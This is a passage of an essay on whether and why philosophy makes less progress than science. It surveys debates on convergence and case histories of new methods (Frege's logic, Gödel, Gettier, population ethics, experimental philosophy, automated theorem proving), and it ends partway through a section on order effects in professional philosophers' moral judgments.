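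Arguments may have more effect where people have not yet taken sides. Chalmers has the impression that he and Andy Clark persuaded more people that a tool such as a notebook can be part of someone's mind than he has persuaded to give up physicalism. He thinks this is because people had weaker opinions about the first issue. One philosopher's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that effort may achieve more on new questions than on old ones where people have already taken sides.

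Peter van Inwagen draws a more pessimistic conclusion. According to *The Problem of Evil* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he counts an argument as successful if its proponent would win over an audience of ideal reasoners in a debate on an issue about which they had no opinion. He thinks no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion meets this standard. Chalmers replies that real philosophers are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show what ideal reasoners would conclude. In *Philosophical success*, Hanna (2015) rejects the standard and proposes one that philosophical arguments can meet. Even if correct, neither reply would affect the comparative thesis, which is about what real philosophers have come to agree on.

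Disagreement may also be a reason for philosophers to give up their own opinions. Coliva and Doulas describe an argument that you should suspend judgment when someone as able and well informed as you disagrees with you, and that philosophers are very often in this position. One response is that a person who has reasoned correctly may keep their opinion. Chalmers accepts this in some cases, and says he would know he was conscious however many colleagues denied it. But he doubts that a community can know the answer to a question on which its members are seriously divided. This matters to outsiders who need advice, because a government that consults a philosopher who knows the right answer will also find equally qualified philosophers who give a different one.

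### The claim that there has been no progress at all

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, goes much further than Chalmers. He imagines Aristotle arriving on a modern campus. In a physics lecture Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and in biology that all life on Earth is related, and he faints from shock. Then he goes to classes on metaphysics and ethics, where he understands the discussion and raises his hand to correct the professor. Dietrich also points out that physicists learn relativity without reading Einstein's papers, while philosophers still study the original works of Frege and Wittgenstein. In his view, philosophers return to the old texts because they have no accepted theory to replace them.

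Aristotle would have a harder time in a logic class. He invented the subject, but his system could not properly handle statements such as "every number is smaller than some other number", which first-year students now learn to analyze. Philosophers, including Frege and Russell, did much of the work that made this possible. Dietrich acknowledges that philosophers have new logics and concepts but denies that these amount to progress. He asks for true theories that most philosophers accept. He is again demanding convergence on the big questions, and his conclusion that there has been no progress follows only if nothing else counts as progress.

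Dietrich explains the failure by saying that every philosophical problem involves a clash between points of view. He starts from Thomas Nagel's idea that from the inside we seem to choose freely, while from the outside our actions look like the effects of earlier causes. He thinks that some point of view always supports each answer, and that philosophers can never establish which one is right. If so, no amount of money or talent would speed philosophy up. But he admits that this explanation is itself philosophy, which on his own account will not win general acceptance. The explanation also fits badly with cases like Gettier's, in which most philosophers did change their minds.

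Any clear example of progress would count against the claim that philosophy makes none, and Frances offers many in *Extensive philosophical agreement and progress*. He argues that philosophers agree on a great deal of substance, including reasons for or against particular views, elementary truths about basic notions, and highly conditional claims. He later listed 200 facts that he believes virtually all philosophers know and other people don't, as Daily Nous' *progress in philosophy* reports.

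Tőzsér (2023), in *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge*, lists very similar points of agreement to Frances's but draws the opposite conclusion. Philosophers agree, for example, that nobody can know something false, that determinism is different from fatalism, and that not all mental states are tendencies to behave in certain ways. They also agree on many claims of the form "if this theory is true, then so is that one". Tőzsér finds this painfully little to show for 2,500 years of work, given that philosophers set out to discover whether there is a God and whether we are free. So he and Frances disagree less about what philosophers have learned than about how valuable it is. Frances's examples refute Dietrich, but they don't undermine the comparative thesis, because hardly any of them answers a big question.

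Timothy Williamson's defense of philosophy has the same limitation. He says philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, and much more in 1964 than in 1924. Chalmers agrees, but thinks most of this knowledge concerns smaller questions, the connections between ideas, and how particular arguments bear on a conclusion. Small results could still matter a great deal for the future if they eventually added up to answers to the big questions. That would require philosophers to build on one another's work as scientists do.

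### Whether philosophers should be expected to agree

LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) presents a paper by Lewis Ross, published in the Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society, about why philosophers rarely build on one another's results. Like scientists, philosophers now break big questions into small ones and publish thousands of specialized papers. But they are reluctant to take one another's conclusions on trust. A chemist will use a colleague's measurement without repeating it, while few moral philosophers will accept that an act is wrong because a respected colleague has published an argument that it is. If nobody relies on the small results, it is hard to see how they could combine to answer anything larger, and much of the work looks pointless.

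Ross argues that trust is reasonable among people who share their main assumptions and methods. Someone who judges policies by their effects on welfare can rely on a like-minded colleague's analysis of a health program, and one theorist of voting can rely on another's proof. He therefore suggests looking for progress within these research communities rather than in the profession as a whole. A community that started from true assumptions and used reliable methods could come to know the answer to a big question even if its rivals denied it. It would have been lucky to start from true assumptions, but Ross thinks this kind of luck doesn't prevent knowledge. A child who happens to attend a school that teaches evolution instead of creationism still gains knowledge. Some philosophers may therefore already know the answers to some big questions.

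This is a good reply to the charge that specialized work is pointless. It doesn't answer the comparative thesis, which is about the profession as a whole, and Chalmers already allows that some groups within it may have converged on the truth. Ross also accepts that most research communities are probably wrong, since they contradict one another. The comparison with schools is less reassuring for outsiders, who can look up the evidence for evolution but have no similar way to find out which school of ethics is right.

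The same point affects how much extra funding would achieve. Suppose a donor divides a grant equally among ten communities with incompatible theories of morality. At most one of the theories is true, so at least nine-tenths of the money goes towards developing false ones. That money need not be wasted, since a mistaken community may produce objections and tools that others can use, which Ross would call promoting progress without being part of it.

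Keren rejects the test of convergence because he thinks the main goal of philosophy is to understand its problems. He concludes that a lack of agreement is no sign that philosophy has made less progress towards its goal than science has towards its own. He relies on the fact that people can know an answer without understanding it. If a reliable authority told you that moral realism was true, you might know it was true but have little idea why. But someone who has to decide how to treat a possibly conscious machine needs the answer as well as an understanding of the problem.

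A more radical suggestion is that agreement would be a bad sign. *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (Helton 2024) questions the common assumption that an ideal philosophical community would agree on the central questions. An earlier draft compares two large, very long-lived communities that produce a great many books and papers. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the basics, for instance that morality is entirely about maximizing pleasure, and argues only about the details. In the other, new generations keep overturning whatever their predecessors agreed on. Helton thinks something must be wrong with the first community, while the second might be ideal.

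Helton doubts that the first community seems strange merely because philosophers are used to disagreement. Unfamiliar things don't always put people off, since many people longed to fly before there were aircraft. She concludes that either a community that converges has some philosophical defect, or our methods are so inadequate that they could never produce philosophical knowledge, and we can't imagine how a good community could use them to reach agreement.

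The reaction to the first community may depend on why we suppose its members agree. Centuries of the same opinions suggest dogma or social pressure. If we learned that its members had found a proof that no newcomer or outsider could fault, we might think they had succeeded, as we do when mathematicians agree. Helton argues against explaining the reaction away by assuming dogma or social pressure, but the contrast with mathematics makes her other option, that philosophical methods are primitive, at least as plausible. A donor should support a wide variety of views if agreement is a defect, but should look for better methods if the current ones are primitive, because more work with those will achieve little.

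### What would make effort pay off

Premise deniability lets philosophers avoid agreement, but it doesn't explain why they have so few premises that everyone accepts. Chalmers discusses seven deeper explanations and thinks all of them may be partly right. They have very different implications for whether more effort would help.

The most popular explanation is that when researchers find a reliable way to answer a philosophical question, they tend to form a new discipline, as they did in physics, psychology and linguistics. The questions left in philosophy are therefore the ones that nobody yet knows how to answer. If this is the main reason for the lack of convergence, effort can be very productive, especially if it goes into developing methods. But most of the gains will appear outside philosophy departments, and a funder who measured only agreement among philosophers would miss them. Chalmers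 points out that the new disciplines often leave the original question unanswered. Psychologists have learned a great deal about memory and perception without settling how the mind is related to the body. The explanation also leaves open why researchers found reliable methods for some questions centuries ago and still have none for others.

If philosophers disagree because they use words differently, they could make progress quickly and easily. A compatibilist may call an act free when the person does it for their own reasons and without compulsion. An opponent may call it free only if the person is its ultimate source. They could agree on every fact about the act and still argue over whether it was free. To test whether their dispute is merely verbal, they can stop using the word "free" and try to state what they disagree about. Chalmers believes that many disputes about free will and language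 are partly verbal. Often, though, a real disagreement remains that more clarification will not settle, such as whether someone who is not the ultimate source of an act can deserve punishment for it.

More effort would help less if philosophers had no facts to discover. On an anti-realist view of ethics, extra research cannot bring people closer to a moral truth independent of what they think, though it may help them work out what their own values imply. Chalmers has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics, but he notes that it would not explain why philosophers disagree about whether moral realism is true. He finds anti-realism about all of philosophy implausible.

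Another possible explanation is that philosophical claims are too far from any evidence that could test them. More thinking would then achieve little, but new evidence might help. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of what makes a human life good, which depends partly on what human beings are like, and psychologists and anthropologists can investigate that. The essay describes an imagined philosophical version of the Manhattan Project, the huge wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, in which philosophers would work with experts from many other fields. Nobody has tried this on such a scale. Chalmers doubts that distance from evidence is enough to explain the disagreement, because theories about the distant past and the very small are also remote from observation, yet scientists still converge on many of them.

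Academic incentives may also be to blame. A philosopher can build a career on objections to a famous argument but gets little reward for confirming that it works. If that is the main obstacle, hiring more philosophers on the same terms would mostly produce more objections, and it would be better to change what journals and departments reward. Rewarding agreement is risky too, because people can agree for bad reasons. Quine attacked the idea that some statements are true purely because of what they mean, and the idea was unpopular for decades afterward. Chalmers thinks this was partly due to Quine's position in the profession and his influence on graduate students. But scientists also have careers to protect, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such factors explain why biologists could map the human genome while philosophers cannot solve the mind–body problem.

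The remaining explanations concern the human mind. The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that some correct answers may be too unwelcome for people to accept, for instance if there is no God, no free will and no morality that binds us. Less biased judges might then do better with the arguments we already have. Colin McGinn thinks the obstacle is deeper. As Dietrich summarizes his view, we understand things by seeing how simple parts combine into complex wholes, which works well in science but not for philosophical problems. An evolutionary explanation is that being good at philosophy did not help our ancestors survive. Chalmers objects that the same seems true of abstract mathematics, at which people have done very well.

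Van Inwagen also thinks humans are probably not intelligent enough for the big questions. He argues that if we were far above the level they require, we would have made more progress by now, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were exactly at that level. Chalmers replies that the coincidence may be real. Humans seem to be only just clever enough for much of science and mathematics, where centuries of work have answered hard questions, and philosophy could be similar but slower.

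If McGinn and van Inwagen are right, more effort by people as they are now will not answer the big questions. Chalmers notes that enhanced humans or artificial minds might still answer them. But on Dietrich's reading of McGinn, we would not understand the answers even if someone gave them to us, just as a dog could not follow an explanation of how a factory makes its toys. Chalmers thinks nobody yet knows whether humans can answer the questions. He recommends assuming that we can, and looking for new methods and concepts that might help us do so.

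## Case histories of new philosophical methods

If philosophers disagree partly because their methods cannot compel agreement, the results of earlier methods should give some idea of what a new one could do. Over the past 150 years philosophers have adopted modern logic, made heavy use of counterexamples, axiomatized parts of ethics, run experiments on people's judgments and checked arguments by computer. For each method, we can ask what philosophers could newly do with it, what they settled and how long it took.

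### Frege's logic

Aristotle's logic, the standard theory of deduction for most of the subject's history, covers sentences that relate two general terms, such as "all horses are animals", and shows which pairs of them imply a third. Its weakness with sentences that combine "every" and "some" shows up in this inference:

1. There is a philosopher whom every student admires.
2. So every student admires some philosopher or other.

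The inference is plainly valid, but the reverse is not, since each student might admire a different philosopher. Aristotle's theory treats "admires some philosopher" as a single term, so it cannot explain why the inference works in only one direction.

Gottlob Frege published a notation in 1879 that explains why "some philosopher is admired by every student" implies "every student admires some philosopher", but not the reverse. He treated "admires" as a relation between two things, and let "every" and "some" govern variables one after the other. In modern symbols, with x standing for students and y for philosophers, the premise is ∃y∀x A(x,y), "there is a y such that every x admires y", and the conclusion is ∀x∃y A(x,y), "for every x there is a y such that x admires y". If p is the philosopher in the premise, then any student you pick admires p, and therefore admires some philosopher. The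 reverse inference fails because different students may admire different philosophers.

Frege's book had few readers at first. His ideas spread mainly through Russell, who with Whitehead published a huge logical treatment of mathematics between 1910 and 1913. Logicians found definite answers to the main questions about the new logic within a generation. In 1929 Gödel proved that a short list of rules is enough to derive every valid inference in the basic part of this logic, where "every" and "some" range only over individual things. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every inference in this part, whether it is valid.

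Frege was less successful in his own aim, which was to show that arithmetic is part of logic. One of his axioms implied that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In June 1902 Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Frege replied within a week, accepting that the axiom led to a contradiction. Whether arithmetic is part of logic is still an open question. Since the 1980s some philosophers have derived arithmetic from a weaker principle, that two groups have the same number of members if and only if their members can be paired off, but others deny that this principle belongs to logic. The new logic did not end disagreement about logic itself either, since logicians are split almost evenly over the classical rules.

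### Gödel and Hilbert's program

In the 1920s, Hilbert responded to contradictions like Russell's by proposing a way to secure mathematics against them. Mathematicians would write all of mathematics down as axioms and mechanical rules. They would then use only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which nobody doubted, to prove that the rules could never produce a contradiction. This philosophical program had an unusually exact test of success, so it could be shown to fail.

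Gödel announced the first of two damaging theorems in September 1930 and published both in 1931. He gave every formula and every proof in a formal system a number, which turned claims about what the system can prove into claims about numbers, and any system that includes basic arithmetic can express those. He constructed a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false. So a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

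The other theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside the system. The system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Hilbert's elementary reasoning cannot prove the consistency of arithmetic either, unless it goes beyond the whole of arithmetic.

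John von Neumann had worked on Hilbert's program. Within about two months of hearing Gödel's announcement, he worked out the result about consistency and concluded that the program had failed. Gödel was more cautious in print and allowed that there might be elementary proofs that the system could not express. Most logicians came to share von Neumann's view. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic, but he needed a principle that arithmetic cannot justify.

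*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* counts the effect of Gödel's work on formalism, the view that mathematics is the manipulation of symbols by rules, as a partial exception to the pattern that new methods do not settle big questions. It is only partial because revised versions of formalism still have serious defenders. Philosophers got much poorer results when they applied the theorems to the question of whether the mind is a machine. In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued that it cannot be, because we can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true and the machine cannot prove it. Critics replied that we can see this only if we know that the machine's formal system is consistent, which we may not. The theorem is as secure here as it was against Hilbert, but Lucas's argument needs this extra premise, which opponents can reject.

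### Gettier's counterexamples

Gettier's 1963 paper was three pages long and used almost no symbolism. One of its two cases, retold in *Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), concerns two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and he had good reason for it, but it was true because of coins he had never counted, and he doesn't seem to have known it.

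A definition of knowledge is a claim about every possible case, so one exception refutes it. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) reports that most philosophers who read Gettier's paper agreed that its cases were a serious problem for the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. They then made dozens of proposals to repair the definition by adding a condition, but none has won wide acceptance.

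Michael Clark published one of the first responses to Gettier's paper in the year it appeared. He proposed that, for a person to have knowledge, their grounds must contain no false belief. This deals with Smith, who relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. But in 1976 Alvin Goldman described a driver who looks at a barn and believes that it is a barn. He is right, but he doesn't know that almost every other "barn" in the district is a painted front that would have fooled him. He has not reasoned from anything false, yet many philosophers judge that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn, though others think he does.

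Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that these failures follow a recipe. It applies to any definition on which a person could meet every condition for knowledge except truth. A philosopher describes a case in which bad luck makes such a person's belief false, then adds unrelated good luck that makes it true after all. The belief then meets every condition, but it is true only by accident. If Zagzebski is right, no definition works unless its other conditions guarantee truth. Timothy Williamson has gone further and argued that knowledge cannot be defined as belief plus something else. Sixty years of work have made it much clearer what a definition would have to do, but have not produced one that epistemologists accept.

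The speed of the original refutation is less impressive than it looks. Russell had published the stopped-clock case in 1948, and the Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara discussed similar cases in the eighth century. In one, someone sees a swarm of insects above a fire that is not yet smoking, mistakes the insects for smoke, and correctly concludes that there is a fire. Counterexamples of this kind became influential only once many philosophers were looking for exact definitions. Hall and colleagues also note that some scholars question how widely earlier philosophers accepted the definition. If few did, Gettier refuted a fairly recent view rather than an ancient consensus.

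### Axioms in population ethics

Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Henry Sidgwick saw in 1874 that it matters whether we aim for the greatest total well-being or the greatest average, but the subject became a field of its own only after Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Suppose we can measure how good a life is on a scale where 0 marks a life that is just not worth living. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 each, have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 1 each, have a total of 2 trillion. The view that a greater total is always better implies that the second outcome is better, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Judging by the average avoids this, but it implies that if everyone alive were in torment, at −100, adding more people at −90 would be an improvement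 because it would raise the average.

Parfit also found that one can reach the repugnant conclusion without assuming that totals are all that matters. The following version uses three outcomes:

| Outcome | People and well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion |
| B | the same 10 billion at 101, and 10 billion more at 41 | 1.42 trillion |
| C | the 20 billion people of B, all at 75 | 1.5 trillion |

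B seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, since it has the same number of people, with more total well-being, shared equally. If "better than" is transitive, C is also better than A. C has twice as many people as A and a lower quality of life. After sixteen such rounds, there are about 655 trillion people at a well-being level of about 1, and by the same reasoning this outcome is better than A.

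Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion must therefore reject one of the steps. Yew-Kwang Ng turned a conflict of this kind into a theorem in 1989, and Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved several others from weaker assumptions. Each theorem shows that no theory can meet every condition on a list, including theories that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a counterexample refutes only one theory at a time. Philosophers in this field can now stop looking for a theory that avoids all the unwelcome implications those conditions exclude.

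Philosophers still disagree about which implication to accept. One proposal is to subtract a positive level, such as 10, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. Adding huge numbers of people at level 1 then makes things worse, which blocks the repugnant conclusion. But adding a hundred people with modestly good lives, at 5, lowers the total by 500, while adding one person in torment, at −100, lowers it by only 110. So on this theory, adding the person in torment is better. Others deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, and some accept the repugnant conclusion.

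In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. They agreed that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They did not agree on a theory, or on whether the conclusion is true. The signatories chose to sign, so we can't infer from the statement what most specialists think. The statement, published 37 years after Parfit's book, is a rare case of philosophers trying to record a shared result as scientists do.

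### Experiments on intuitions

Gettier's argument depends on readers agreeing that Smith does not know. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested whether people outside philosophy agree by presenting such cases to students and counting their answers, a method that became known as experimental philosophy. In one case, Bob's friend Jill has owned a Buick for years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that she has replaced it with another American make. Most Western students said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, but most of those with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds said that he knows it.

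This was alarming, because a theory of knowledge built on Western judgments might merely describe a Western concept. But as Machery and colleagues point out, the study included only 23 people from each Asian group, and the answer that philosophers expect was given by 43 percent of one group and 39 percent of the other. Ten people out of 23 is no evidence of what most people in a group think, because a sample of that size from an evenly divided group would include ten or fewer such answers about a third of the time.

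Machery and colleagues, who included Stich, ran a larger test in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, each in a local language. In one case, a man hears that a hospital has admitted a patient with his wife's name, and rushes there. The patient is someone else, but his wife is in another hospital. Participants could say either that he knew his wife was in hospital or that he felt he knew but didn't. In this case and a similar one, between 65 and 95 percent of people in each country denied that the character knew. Kim and Yuan's *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US* also reported agreement where the early study had found a difference.

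*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, a follow-up by Machery, Stich and colleagues, used the hospital case with 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. It reports that most people at 23 of the sites, usually 70 to 90 percent, denied that the man knew. The exception was a sample of 21 Bedouins in Israel. But the wording of the question made a great difference. When the researchers simply asked whether the man knew, without offering the option that he only thought he knew, most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said yes. One explanation is that people often use "know" to mean "feel sure". Another is that the fuller question prompts people to draw a distinction they would not otherwise draw.

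Hall and colleagues avoided that risk to some extent by comparing each Gettier case with a matching case of ordinary knowledge. Among 4,724 people in 19 regions, participants were 1.86 times more likely to credit someone with knowledge in the ordinary cases. The effect was smallest for a story similar to the barn story, about a man who correctly identifies an animal surrounded by near-identical animals of another species. Philosophers are also divided over this type of case. Some differences between countries may also be real. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey compared two kinds of Gettier case in the United States and India, and some of their results did not fit a pattern common to both countries.

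The founding claim therefore did not hold up, but researchers in the field did most of the correcting themselves, in about fifteen years. They also checked their other results. Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, had 20 research teams in eight countries repeat a representative sample of 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70 percent of the studies replicated. A similar project in psychology three years earlier had replicated fewer than half of its studies.

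Most of the studies that replicated changed the content of a story and recorded how people's answers changed. Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* reports that studies of differences between groups of people often failed to replicate, but a critic there objects that the sample contained too few of them to support a general conclusion. Cova and colleagues make a similar point. One of three such failures was a study that had originally found no difference between groups, whereas the replication found one.

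Experimental philosophers still dispute how much intuitions vary. Joshua Knobe, one of the field's founders, has argued that they are surprisingly stable across populations. Machery and Stich replied with a list of 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report differences, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*. Because the list includes only studies that found differences, we can't use it to estimate how common differences are. In the 24-site study, answers also varied with personality and with scores on a short test of reflective thinking. The odds of giving the philosophers' answer were two to three times as high for people with the top score as for people who scored zero.

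These experiments settled some questions about what people think, which philosophers had previously answered by consulting themselves and their colleagues, but they didn't settle what knowledge is. Even if everyone agreed about Smith, the shared judgment could still be wrong, and philosophers would still lack a definition of knowledge. Chalmers thinks experimental philosophy has affected the big questions mainly by making philosophers less confident of their answers.

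### Arguments checked by computer

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. Gödel wrote one in symbolic form and showed it to the logician Dana Scott in 1970. In 2013 the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the argument's axioms to LEO-II, a program that searches for proofs. The program found that the axioms in Gödel's manuscript contradict one another, which nobody had noticed in more than forty years.

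Gödel defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property, and included necessary existence among the positive properties. His axioms imply that any positive property could belong to something, so something could exist necessarily. But two of his definitions imply that nothing could. He defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily brings with it all the thing's other properties, and he said that a thing exists necessarily if each of its essences must belong to something. An impossible property, such as not being identical to oneself, counts as an essence of everything, because nothing could have it and so it is trivially true that anything that had it would have every other property too. A thing could then exist necessarily only if something had the impossible property, so nothing could exist necessarily.

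Scott's version, which most philosophers had been discussing, adds that a thing's essence must be a property it has. This removes the contradiction, and the computer confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent and imply the existence of a God-like being. It also confirmed Howard Sobel's 1987 objection that the axioms imply that every truth is necessary, so nobody could ever have done anything differently. Most people will take this as a good reason to reject at least one of the axioms.

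Computers have also simplified arguments. In 2011 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reported that a theorem prover had derived the conclusion of Anselm's eleventh-century ontological argument, as they had formalized it, from definitions and just one of their premises. They had thought the other premises were needed too. The method is appealing because it gives definite answers about consistency and validity, and because a machine can search for errors people overlook. But the computer-generated refutation of Gödel's axioms was so hard to read that Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo did not publish a full explanation until 2016. Someone must also translate an argument from ordinary language into symbols, a task that AI systems can now attempt, and philosophers can disagree about whether the translation is faithful. No one appears to have changed their mind about God as a result, and there is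 little reason why they should, since a valid argument can have false premises.

### Which questions the methods settled

In all these cases philosophers reached agreement sooner on negative, conditional and formal claims than on positive answers to big questions. One would expect this, because a single exception refutes a general claim, while a positive theory has to hold in every case anyone can think of. Conditional claims are easier still to accept, because people who reject the conclusion can accept the conditional and reject the premises.

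The pattern has exceptions in both directions. In 1936 Turing asked what it is to calculate something by following a fixed procedure, and answered by describing an idealized machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Logicians accepted this positive analysis within a few years, partly because several quite different definitions turned out to cover the same calculations. Independent proposals about knowledge or justice have not converged in this way. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings, not just on what is in their heads. This is also a positive thesis, and it did fairly well. Of the philosophers surveyed in 2009, 51 percent accepted a similar view about the content of thoughts and 20 percent rejected it.

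Negative claims can also remain unsettled for a long time. The surgeon who kills one patient to save five is a counterexample to simple forms of consequentialism, much as Gettier's story about Smith is a counterexample to a definition of knowledge. Yet consequentialism survives, both in revised forms and among people who reject the intuition. Epistemologists largely gave up the definition because of Gettier's story, while 29 researchers in population ethics agreed that implying the repugnant conclusion, though strongly counterintuitive, is not enough reason to reject a theory. The difference seems to lie in what people must give up to keep the intuition. Little else depended on the old definition of knowledge, whereas the theorems show that anyone who insists on avoiding the repugnant conclusion must give up something else that seems just as obvious.

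Chalmers reviews a longer list of recent methods, including the analysis of ordinary language, phenomenology (the close description of experience), feminist philosophy and the use of results from science. He concludes that all of them produced insights without bringing convergence on the big questions. His partial exceptions, besides Gödel's theorem, are the effect of evolution on belief in God and the effect of relativity on presentism, the view that only the present exists. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now, and physics gives no reason to prefer one observer's answer. Some presentists reply that there is a real present that physics cannot detect. Chalmers thinks that scientific and formal methods have most effect on questions that are already close to science or mathematics, and that they have rarely produced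 consensus in ethics.

### Successes without a comparison group

Case histories like these are a biased sample, because people remember the methods that worked. In the seventeenth century, Leibniz hoped for a symbolic language in which people could settle disputes by calculating, and Spinoza set out his ethics as proofs modeled on geometry. In the early twentieth century, Edmund Husserl promised to make philosophy a rigorous science. In the 1950s, many philosophers at Oxford expected that close attention to ordinary words would dissolve traditional problems. None of these efforts brought the agreement its supporters hoped for, and a list that included every such attempt would show a much lower success rate.

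We also cannot observe how much Frege or Gödel sped up philosophy, because we cannot see how it would have developed without them. The nearest substitute is to look for people who had the same ideas independently. Charles Peirce and his student O. H. Mitchell developed their own notation for "every" and "some" in the early 1880s, apparently without knowing Frege's. Emil Post had found much of the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness result by the early 1920s but did not publish it. This suggests that both discoveries would have come within a decade or so anyway. Gettier's case suggests the opposite, since a very similar example had been in print for fifteen years without much effect.

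Counts of publications could provide better evidence, but the existing ones only measure how widely philosophers use a method. Samuel Fletcher, Joshua Knobe and colleagues compared samples of philosophy papers from the late 2000s and the late 2010s. The share that used probability theory had roughly tripled, while the share that used logic had hardly changed. To test whether probability theory helped philosophers answer questions faster, someone would have to list the questions that were open at the start, follow them for several decades, and compare those where philosophers used the method with similar ones where they didn't. Even then, philosophers tend to apply formal methods to the questions that look most tractable, which would partly explain a higher rate of success.

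## Experiments on philosophers' judgment and on the effects of moral argument

Researchers can compare philosophers with other people, and people who have studied a moral argument with people who haven't, though they can't experiment on the history of philosophy itself. The first comparison helps show whether philosophical training makes judgments about cases more reliable, which matters because many philosophical arguments rest on such judgments. The second can show whether moral philosophy changes what people do.

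### The order of moral dilemmas

If the order of two stories changes someone's verdicts, something besides the merits of the cases is probably influencing them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups for this effect. One pair of stories came from the trolley problem. In Switch, you divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you save the five by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path.

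Most people think it wrong to push the man. People who consider Push first tend to rate Switch as equally bad, while those who consider Switch first often find it acceptable and still condemn Push. The order of the cases affected philosophers, including those with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialty or competence in ethics, about as much as everyone else.

Order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. When the order of another pair of stories favored the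 same answer, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. He suggests that some philosophers were choosing principles to rationalize verdicts they had reached for other reasons. That would be a serious problem for reflective equilibrium, which does not protect against an irrelevant factor that shifts both principles and judgments.

A larger study replicated the effect on verdicts but not the effect on principles. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or a story called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path. The table shows how many people gave both stories the same rating.

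| Participants and stories | Same rating when Switch came first, percent | Same rating when Switch came second, percent |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Switch and Push | 24 | 45 |
| All participants, Switch and Drop | 46 | 70 |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26 | 56 |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42 | 52 |

The difference between the ethics specialists and the other philosophers could be due to chance, since there were only 99 specialists in this comparison and the researchers made many such comparisons. But there is no sign that specializing in ethics helped. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were also no less affected by order.

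The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that under the safe program 600 people would certainly die. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32 percent when they described lives saved. Among the other academics, 83 and 43 percent did.

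Half the participants were told to consider different versions of each case and different ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, but the order and wording of the cases influenced them just as much.

One objection is that it may be rational to be influenced by the wording. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", the safe program does sound better in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whenever it appeared. Instead, preferences moved closer to an even split when participants had just seen a similar case with the opposite wording.

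It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these cases. Question order made little difference in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey except on the trolley problem, so verdicts on Switch may be unusually easy to shift.

### Evidence of an advantage

Later experiments have found a few signs that philosophers resist irrelevant influences better than other people. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople online on five moral stories, each framed in two ways. In one story, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", and others read that he should make it, which will result in the fisherman being killed.

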